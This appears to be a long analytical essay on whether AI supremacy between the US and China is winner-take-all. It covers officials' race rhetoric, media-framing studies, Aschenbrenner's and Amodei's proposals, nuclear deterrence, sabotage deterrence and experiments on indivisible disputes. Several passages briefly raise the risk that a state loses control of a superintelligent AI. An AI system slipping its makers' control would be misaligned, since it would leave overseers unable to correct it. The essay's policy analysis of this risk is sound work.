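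Biden's officials seem to have put it more strongly in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes Axios reporters' account of background conversations with his senior team. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but the reporters understood them to mean that nothing mattered as much as keeping China from getting there first. This is modest evidence that the officials believed it, since they weren't addressing voters, but a background briefing is still meant to influence what journalists write.

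The Trump administration made winning the AI race its official goal in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", with more than 90 policy actions. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The country with the largest AI ecosystem, according to the plan, will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, a passage quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). The plan compares the AI race to the space race, which the United States won, and calls it imperative that America and its allies win this one too.

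Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, objects that AI has no milestone as clear as the moon landing, since even AGI is too loosely defined to serve as one. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's complaint, but Goddard's theory predicts such a reaction when an argument appeals to one side and offends the other.

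Members of the administration have described the stakes in different ways. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused its work on AI, it might be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI that the People's Republic of China controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said winning meant that the world runs on American technology, not China's.

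On 14 September 2026, President Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He said that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presents the post as a rejection of fears about the technology. A week later, Trump predicted that AI would be bigger than the internet, according to *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (Bolt, 2026). The comparison is odd for a race with a single winner, because although the internet made some American companies extremely rich, other countries use it too, and several have built large internet companies of their own.

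*Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House* (De La Garza, 2026) reports that on 8 October Trump announced, without explanation, that the White House would consider anyone who said "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Many arguments for permanent dominance depend on superintelligence in the researchers' sense. If officials call every chatbot super intelligence, they make it harder to distinguish a lead in today's products from a lead that might let a country dominate its rivals. By 6 November Trump was talking about money again, and *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) describes him praising the "riches" that AI brings amid growing grassroots opposition.

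### One race, many policies

Members of Congress from both parties say there is an AI race, but they disagree about how to respond. Roll Call collected examples from early 2026. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, spoke of an "AI arms race" while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. His colleague Andy Barr thought America was about to lose because China was building coal-fired power plants, and he wanted America to use more coal. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said the administration was giving away America's advantages by letting companies sell certain less advanced AI chips to China.

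This fits Goddard's prediction that politicians will use the language when they need something at home. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition with China is real but that people use the story of a race "to unlock" other policies, which ought to be judged on their own merits. The same evidence also gives some reason to doubt that the language has yet committed politicians for or against a particular settlement with China, since they use one phrase to defend both looser rules and tighter export controls. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the line about winning the race had become "commonplace", and worried that people kept repeating it without a strategy.

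Some politicians turn the forecast into a moral claim. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks called the competition "a moral race for our country" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A country that sees the race this way could find it harder to compromise than one seeking only an economic advantage.

Such talk is harder to find among leaders outside the United States and Russia. *The three main doctrines* quotes the view that the stronger forms of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West. Chinese planners have compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, which many countries adopted. American officials often doubt that this comparison reflects what Beijing wants. Chhabra (2025), a former adviser in Biden's White House, told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies, by making China independent of foreign supplies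 and everyone else dependent on China. Both accounts could be right, since a government can want dominance without saying so. But a Chinese leader who has never publicly promised to win an AI race would have less to retract when agreeing to a deal.

### Counting the race talk

Collecting quotations like this could make the rhetoric look more common than it is. *Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to measure its frequency by searching more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of AI as a race between governments or companies. The number of such articles grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015.

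The researchers also sorted the articles by purpose. Most used the idea of competition to explain the state of the world, while a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the idea itself. In the United States, calls for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Elsewhere, they came most often from the French and Russian governments.

A much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with frames about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and new wealth.

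| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 per cent of the articles used none of them. Many were ordinary financial reporting. As in the earlier study, the competition frame's share peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. The American press was therefore already talking of a race before Putin's remark and China's national AI plan of 2017.

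These figures are a rough guide to winner-take-all rhetoric. The search covered words such as "arms race", "battle" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would miss an article that developed the idea over several paragraphs. It also counted competition between companies. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied more than a fifth of the occurrences (380 of 1,702). Calling AI development a race also doesn't necessarily imply that the winner takes everything, since the runner-up in most races usually gets something.

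Both studies also end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and politicians began to pay AI far more attention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups statements from the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 into themes, and one that recurs is "AI nationalism". Industry witnesses treated competition with China as a reason for light regulation, and one warned senators against copying the Chinese model. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, used patriotic language to support rules, speaking of an "American way of putting things in place". The study doesn't measure whether the theme has grown.

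The public may care less about AI leadership than its representatives do. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, cited by Roll Call, 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". If roughly that share of voters is committed to it, a president who wanted a deal with China would disappoint fewer voters than one would expect from the speeches. But lock-in depends on the supporters a leader must keep, who may be a small group.

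### What would the winner win?

The speakers mean several things by winning, and only some of those things are hard to share.

| Speaker | What the winner would have | Which kind of supremacy? | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | Rule over the world | Control | No, though he offered to share the technology |
| Schumer | A lead in the economy, science, education and arms | Benefits and capability | Yes, except for being ahead |
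| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Global standards, with economic and military benefits | A mixture, under the name of dominance | In large part |
| Bessent | The power to set the global standard | A limited kind of control | Yes, if they write it together |
| David Sacks | A world that runs on American technology | Benefits | Yes, as market share |
| Vance | Freedom from AI that China controls | Control | Yes, if neither controls the other |
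| Trump, September 2026 | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear |

Sacks's definition is the easiest to bargain over, although he presented it as a victory over China. Countries that buy AI systems can split their spending between American and Chinese suppliers in any proportion, and governments have long negotiated over access to each other's markets. Even without an agreement, one seller would have trouble taking the whole market. Arbel and Tokson argue that customers switch between models based on cost and convenience, and that AI products have few network effects (advantages a product gains because many people already use it). They admit strong arguments on both sides about whether any company could build a lasting advantage.

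A large market share can turn into power over the buyers. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on foreign AI has to worry that the supplier will cut it off. Putin had this danger in mind when he spoke of critical dependence, and Chhabra accuses China of creating it on purpose. The danger gives governments a reason to keep a second supplier or systems of their own, even at a higher price, but it doesn't mean that one country must supply the whole world.

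Vance's fear could also be compatible with a settlement, because he described a defeat America must avoid rather than a prize it must win. Two governments that each want only to escape domination could both succeed. The obstacle is the commitment problem, since neither can be sure that the other will stop once it is safe. Bessent has suggested that a lead can help with bargaining. Axios reported in May 2026 that he expected the United States and China to agree on some protocol for AI safety, which he thought possible only because the United States was ahead. A Commerce Department estimate in the same report put a leading Chinese model only about eight months behind.

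Trump's slogan leaves out what the winner wins, so supporters who expect jobs and investment can agree with it, and so can those who want to defeat China. Parnell's remark about the march of a nation was similarly vague, and the unionists assumed the worst. A Chinese official could reasonably do the same with Trump's slogan. But because Trump has never defined victory, he can declare it whenever he likes, perhaps on signing an agreement.

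"Global dominance" is more specific and harder to reconcile with a deal, but the Action Plan explains it mainly in terms of standards and benefits. Arbel and Tokson point out that lasting military dominance would require the leader to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. None of these appears in the plan's explanation of winning.

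Officials rarely explain how a lead in AI would let one country rule others. The fullest attempts come from outside government, in 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

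## Do the essays urging a national AGI project show that AI supremacy is all or nothing?

Aschenbrenner makes the more detailed argument of the two in *The Free World Must Prevail*, published in June 2024 as part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that faster research would lead to military domination, and he ends with an offer to China. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a doubt about any of them weakens the claim that only one country can win.

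### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from a claim he makes elsewhere in the series, that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they will build better systems, which will in turn build better ones. He calls this an intelligence explosion and thinks it might take AI from roughly human level to well beyond it within months. In his account, whoever has superintelligence would then have billions of automated scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best humans, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would also run the factories, so the leader could outproduce its rivals as well as outinvent them.

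Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead would matter in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

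The arithmetic roughly works. If a century of progress takes ten years, military technology moves ten times as fast as usual, and a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. But Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months could be decisive, and at that pace two months are worth less than two years of ordinary progress. For months to be enough, the explosion would have to be much faster, or the leader would need an early weapon that works without a long build-up. He suggests a few, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces and small drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families.

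Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also has to explain how the leader would overcome deterrence. He expects better sensors to find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. In his scenario, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The leader could then destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties, which would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense.

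Aschenbrenner then considers who would hold this power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Robots could replace both, and near-perfect lie detectors could find anyone disloyal, so a party that controlled superintelligence might never fall. Aschenbrenner says he defends democracy because he is unsure that its values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. This argument is more careful than the usual one about which side deserves to win, but it also raises the stakes, because a defeat that made mistakes permanent would be much worse than a temporary one.

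He wants a lead of about two years, not just a narrow win, for safety reasons. A country only two months ahead would have to rush, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it still controlled its systems. He dismisses a safety treaty as fanciful. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A treaty on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first state to break it could threaten everyone else.

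He wants to negotiate only when America is clearly going to win. He thinks it should then guarantee not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He compares this to how the United States once offered help with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation.

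This offer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the state promising not to interfere could easily destroy China's armed forces whenever it changed its mind, and he doesn't explain what would make it keep that promise. China could foresee this commitment problem, so it would have most reason to act before the American lead became overwhelming. Aschenbrenner half expects this, writing that the incentives for a first strike will initially be "tremendous".

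Powell's condition for preventive war gives a rough idea of the danger. If each side has an even chance of winning today and superintelligence would make the leader certain to win, Δ is 0.5. A patient rival then does better to fight now if fighting would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, but a campaign of sabotage might destroy less.

### Sharing the benefits and keeping control

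Amodei proposed something similar four months later, with more countries on the winning side. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he describes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would be isolated and better off accepting the same terms. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

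AI would create plenty of benefits to share. Amodei thinks that perhaps half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. But he also wants democracies to win the "information war" by providing AI services that autocracies can't block or monitor. He imagines giving everyone an AI adviser even more effective than Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. To the Chinese government, this could look like an offer of medicine and economic growth in return for the eventual end of Communist rule, whereas Aschenbrenner promises not to interfere.

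The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made no offer when it called for a national project. A "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI is the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved that November. Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project priority for supplies. The Commission doesn't explain why AGI would be decisive or what the United States would do once it had it. Its definition of AGI also shifts within a sentence, from systems as good as humans at all cognitive work to systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

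More recent essays have asked for a lead without always calling for a single government project. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Amodei's company, Anthropic, sets a target of a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't repeat his offer to share the benefits with rivals, but it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which Anthropic expects to go best if the United States is far ahead. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that the winner of the AI race will be able to subvert its adversaries and shape the world order through economic and military growth. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, but warns that any winner would still face existential risks if it reached superintelligence.

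| Proposal | Lead sought | What rivals would get | What rivals would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | About two years in superintelligence | Non-interference and the peaceful benefits | Freedom to develop superintelligence as they like |
| The Commission | First to AGI | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Amodei | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies | All the benefits of AI | Competing with the democracies |
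| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months in the best models | Talks on safety | Access to the best American chips and models |

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would both share the benefits of AI with a beaten rival, so neither can think that its income and medicines must all go to one country. But both refuse to share control. Amodei's reason is political: he finds authoritarian rule with powerful AI too terrible to contemplate. Aschenbrenner agrees, but adds a technical reason, that a state could break out of any agreement too quickly for the others to respond. Only the technical reason is specific to AI, since the political one would make it hard to share any great source of power with the Chinese Communist Party.

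### Would a lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether AI could undermine that deterrence. If deterrence failed, according to an article from LawAI, the only country left with usable nuclear weapons might demand tribute from the others or annex large parts of the globe. The article leaves open whether Aschenbrenner is right that AI could cause such a failure.

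Fearon thinks AI is very unlikely to let one country neutralise another's nuclear deterrent. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he describes countermeasures to a series of imagined weapons, and most of them don't require AGI. If AI could hack into the systems that control a country's missiles, the country could cut those systems off from outside networks. If AI gave a country a perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its territory, perhaps by the routes that already carry drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Even if AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

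A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse it at full scale. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to do what the plan required. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only about 37 per cent. A real plan would have backups, so the odds might be much better, but the attacker would be risking its cities on an estimate it had never been able to check.

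Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. This matters a great deal when control is at stake, because a government usually cares more about its own survival than anyone else cares about removing it.

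He concedes that he has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. He accepts that early users of AGI might seize or hold disputed territory, and that a Chinese attack on American forces near Taiwan might become easier. He also expects countermeasures to be costly and sometimes dangerous, since hidden bombs and missiles that nobody can call back would add new risks.

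Much of the disagreement between Fearon and Aschenbrenner is about how much time a rival would have to adapt. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a weapon takes time to put into use, because it requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions. Aschenbrenner expects robots and automated engineers to remove most of this delay, and some of the weapons he describes would be new to everyone. Nobody can settle this in advance, but the attacker has the harder task because it must be almost certain of destroying all of the defender's weapons, while the defender only has to leave some doubt that it can.

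Doubt can also make a defender panic. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was never possible.

AI could give a country a large military advantage without overcoming its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "subnuclear dominance". Their examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's infrastructure. They reserve the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the leader's mercy. A state with subnuclear dominance could demand better terms but not take everything, because its rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

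### Would a lead last long enough?

Aschenbrenner gives one of the best reasons to doubt that AI supremacy is all or nothing. In 2024 he thought security at American AI labs was so poor that China could easily steal their main discoveries. A spy could explain the recipe for a better model in an hour-long call, or steal the finished weights of an automated AI researcher, which would let China start its own intelligence explosion. He concludes that the labs must lock down their secrets.

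Anthropic describes other ways Chinese labs have kept up. They have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to question American models and trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. They have also used smuggled American chips, or trained models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which American export law didn't cover when Anthropic wrote in May 2026. The company thinks a government that closed these channels could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese labs, but its evidence also shows that a lead has been hard to keep.

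The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Anthropic cites an analysis predicting that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But Anthropic says American models are at least "several months" ahead, consistent with the Commerce Department's estimate of about eight months.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts that either country will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he estimates that American companies have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. But he finds little difference between the two countries' best models for many everyday uses, such as translation or routine programming. He thinks the United States could keep its lead in the most advanced models while China spreads cheaper ones around the world and builds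 AI into machines and factories. He wrote soon after President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, a decision he thought made this outcome more likely.

A world like that would suit bargaining, because each side would have something the other wanted. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest in which a country could lose its advantage by adopting AI too slowly. But neither account rules out Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the best models become able to improve themselves. If that happened, leading in robots and exports might not give a country the advantage that matters.

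How much a lead of a few months would matter depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. An eight-month lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary military progress, the size of the lead in the Gulf War, only if progress were 30 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner's figure, a century of progress in a decade, is only ten times as fast. He could reply that progress would be fastest in the first months after AI passes human level, and that early superintelligence might find a weapon that made the average pace irrelevant.

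There is some evidence of acceleration. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think we are arguably in the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. Anthropic expects the cycle to favour whoever has more chips, since more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whose forecast Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. But the fact that AI writes code for new models doesn't establish that progress will be that fast, and faster software research doesn't remove the delays in procurement and production that sceptics point to.

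Acceleration would also help the follower once it reached the same stage. Unless the leader's advantage kept growing, as Anthropic expects it to, it would be at its largest for only a few months. A leader that wanted lasting control would have to use those months to disarm its rival or issue an ultimatum. Aschenbrenner wants to use a lead to slow down and make AI safe, but slowing down would let the rival catch up.

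A short lead in AI can already give a serious advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, to a small group of partners. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst complained that his country was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. This advantage is nearer to subnuclear dominance than to a strategic monopoly.

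### High stakes as a reason not to race

Some writers accept that superintelligence could be decisive and oppose a national project for that reason. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they expect rivals to sabotage any state that openly bids for a strategic monopoly, whether by secretly spoiling the training of its models or by bombing its data centres.

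Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. Preventive attacks have been considered before. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to place data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. States would still compete to make chips and use AI, and would cooperate to keep dangerous systems from terrorists.

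If this is right, a strategic monopoly might be indivisible and still not be worth pursuing, because nobody could complete the attempt. Hendrycks defends the idea again, with Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which argues that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a project that endangered their survival. It is less clear that such threats would work, because a rival would have to notice the project in time, know what to attack, and accept the risk of retaliation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, big companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". Anthropic says Chinese labs have so far responded by copying American models, which is much less drastic than sabotage.

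In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. A rival that expected to lose its independence would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might choose cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike and hope the war stayed small.

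The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win. But the case for racing assumes that governments do understand the stakes, and Katzke and Futerman think a project on this scale would be almost impossible to hide. That leaves a close race, in which the rival thinks it could still win. Aschenbrenner regards this kind of race as the most dangerous because neither side can risk slowing down. The two-year lead he wants for safety would remove the rival's best reason not to attack.

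Winning would be dangerous as well. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is. They argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities rose extremely fast, since other states could otherwise keep up, and that the risk of losing control would be highest in that case.

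Even if the state kept control of its AI, some group of people within it would have to give the orders. Katzke and Futerman think so much power in so few hands would probably end liberal democracy in the country that set out to defend it. Aschenbrenner describes robot police who never refuse an order as a danger of dictatorship, but an elected government could own them too. Fearon argues that if AGI really conferred godlike powers, as in the most extreme forecasts, racing to get them first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with them.

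Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back and races only because it fears the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best if it races while the other holds back. Some invented scores show the difference for one of the two states.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
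| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

With the prisoner's dilemma scores, the state does better by racing, whatever the other state does. With the trust dilemma scores, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Good inspections could therefore be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would also have to punish cheating.

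The scores depend on what each government thinks would happen if it won alone. A leader who expected to control superintelligence and to survive any attack would give racing alone the highest score, and Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties would fully apply. Katzke and Futerman make a strong case that nobody should believe both that superintelligence would be such a powerful weapon and that racing to build it would be safe, but governments may believe both anyway.

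Their hopes for inspection are also open to question. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would need to see a state's military and economic secrets. Both views could be right if building superintelligence required special facilities. But Anthropic expects it to grow out of models that companies already train and sell, on chips that have both civilian and military uses.

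Other critics address the essays directly. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is against American security interests, regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

### What could be indivisible, whatever anyone says?

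The benefits of AI supremacy can't be all or nothing, since the people who most want America to win also propose to share them with the loser. Capability also looks divisible as long as rivals can copy the leader or catch up, and in 2026 China was still within reach of the leader. Capability would become all or nothing only if, at some stage, a lead of months turned into permanent domination. There is no good evidence that such a stage exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

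Control over a nuclear-armed rival might be all or nothing regardless of the rhetoric, but only if several conditions held at once. AI would have to defeat every means of retaliation, including any that a frightened rival devised in the meantime. The lead would have to last long enough to use, and the leader would have to avoid both an attack on its project and losing control of its own AI. These conditions conflict, because a very fast intelligence explosion would make a short lead more valuable but would also leave less time to make the AI safe and give rivals more reason to strike early.

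Even if all of this were possible, the two countries could agree that neither should have control over the other. That is roughly how things stand now. Washington and Beijing each have the final say at home, and nuclear weapons help keep it that way. Aschenbrenner's best argument against extending this arrangement to superintelligence is that somebody would cheat, which is a commitment problem. Whether it can be solved depends largely on whether inspectors could find a secret project, and other states could stop it, before it became decisive.

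## Does describing a dispute as all or nothing change what people will accept?

Even a deal that inspectors could check needs people who are willing to accept it. Researchers have tested parts of Goddard's theory about that willingness on thousands of people. The way a dispute is described had a large effect on what people would accept in some experiments and none in others. Most of the evidence comes from land disputes and games played for small sums, and very little of it is about AI.

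### Who used to own the island?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Belief in territorial indivisibility and public preferences for dispute resolution*, asked 2,621 Japanese adults to imagine that Japan and a neighbouring country both claimed an island. Some read that the island had historically belonged to Japan, some that it had belonged to the neighbour, and some that nobody had owned it. The researchers also varied the neighbour's military strength and whether the island had economic value. Respondents then considered four settlements, ranging from joint sovereignty to Japan keeping the whole island and paying nothing.

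Excluding those who were unsure, 25 per cent of people found it acceptable to share both sovereignty and use when the island was described as once Japanese, compared with 42 and 45 per cent in the other two versions. The island's past mattered more than the neighbour's strength or the island's economic value, neither of which made a difference.

About one person in six rejected every outcome except full Japanese ownership without compensation. In this group, 57 per cent approved of full military action, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. The researchers randomly assigned the island's history but not people's beliefs about compromise, so some of this gap may come from people who were already hawkish.

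Yet 87 per cent of the uncompromising group approved of taking the dispute to the United Nations or the International Court of Justice. This fits Powell's argument that an outside procedure can settle what the parties won't divide, but respondents may just have expected Japan to win. Fang and colleagues point out that Japan doesn't control the islands it disputes with South Korea and Russia, so it has less to lose in court. In an earlier survey by Fang and Li in China, which controls some of the islands it disputes in the South China Sea, only 38 per cent of the uncompromising group supported arbitration.

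The Japanese survey also bears on the commitment problem. One settlement gave Japan the whole island in return for compensating the neighbour. Half the respondents read that international organisations would monitor the settlement, but this made no difference to how many accepted it. The researchers conclude that people care more about the content of a deal than its enforcement. This is only weak evidence against Powell, because Japan would hold the island and do the paying, so the neighbour would need a monitor much more than Japan would.

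Participants in this experiment read a reason to think the island was rightfully theirs, and many concluded, without being told, that it was impossible to share. Winner-take-all rhetoric about AI is mostly a forecast rather than a claim that something rightfully belongs to one side, so it may not affect people the same way.

Appeals to rightful ownership don't always harden opinion either. In *Framing consensus*, Zellman (2015) studied Israeli attitudes to a united Jerusalem, the Golan Heights and parts of the West Bank, all places that Israeli politicians describe as indivisible. Only particular stories rallied people behind each claim, and some stories made people more conciliatory. *Uneven ground* (2018) adds that appeals to intangible values don't necessarily produce more support for nationalist demands than appeals to material ones. So we can't assume that the grandest language about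 AI makes people least willing to compromise.

Some audiences hardly react to how a dispute is described. In *Framing and fighting*, Canetti, Khatib and colleagues (2019) varied the description of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and found no significant effect on the political attitudes of Palestinians in the West Bank. They suggest that living with the conflict every day may have already fixed those attitudes. Few people have comparable experience of a contest between states over AI, so their views might be easier to change.

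*Concessions for concessions sake* comes closer to testing the language of winners and losers. The researchers kept the terms of an Israeli-Palestinian settlement the same and varied whether they presented it as a negotiating defeat for one side. This framing strongly affected approval, but the effect depended on whether the researchers had also made people indignant by reminding them of Palestinian leaders who celebrated attacks on Israeli civilians. People seemed to be reacting morally rather than working out what the settlement would do for their safety or income. If the same is true of AI, calling an even-handed treaty a surrender could be enough to reduce support for it.

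The terms of a settlement can also create winners and losers. In *Shaping sustainable peace*, Sudulich et al. (2026) expected that terms benefiting both communities would unite them, while terms helping one at the other's expense would divide them. Their experiments in Northern Ireland and Cyprus gave this some support, and territory was the most divisive issue.

### Offering money for something sacred

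Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, found that side payments, which are meant to make agreement easier, made it harder for some people. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed the compromises on offer, but some also refused to trade away what was in dispute, however much their people would gain. The researchers counted those who refused as holding a sacred value. By that test, 46 per cent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred.

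Each person read one version of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the experiments with settlers, the versions were:

| Version | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With money | The same, and the United States pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic sacrifice | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

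The symbolic sacrifice changed nothing practical, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

Offers of money softened opposition among settlers who strongly preferred to keep the land but didn't hold it sacred. Among settlers who did hold it sacred, the offers increased anger and support for violence. Palestinian students and refugees who held the disputed issue sacred reacted the same way. These people seem to have taken the offer itself as an insult, whereas in Fearon's model a bigger offer can only help.

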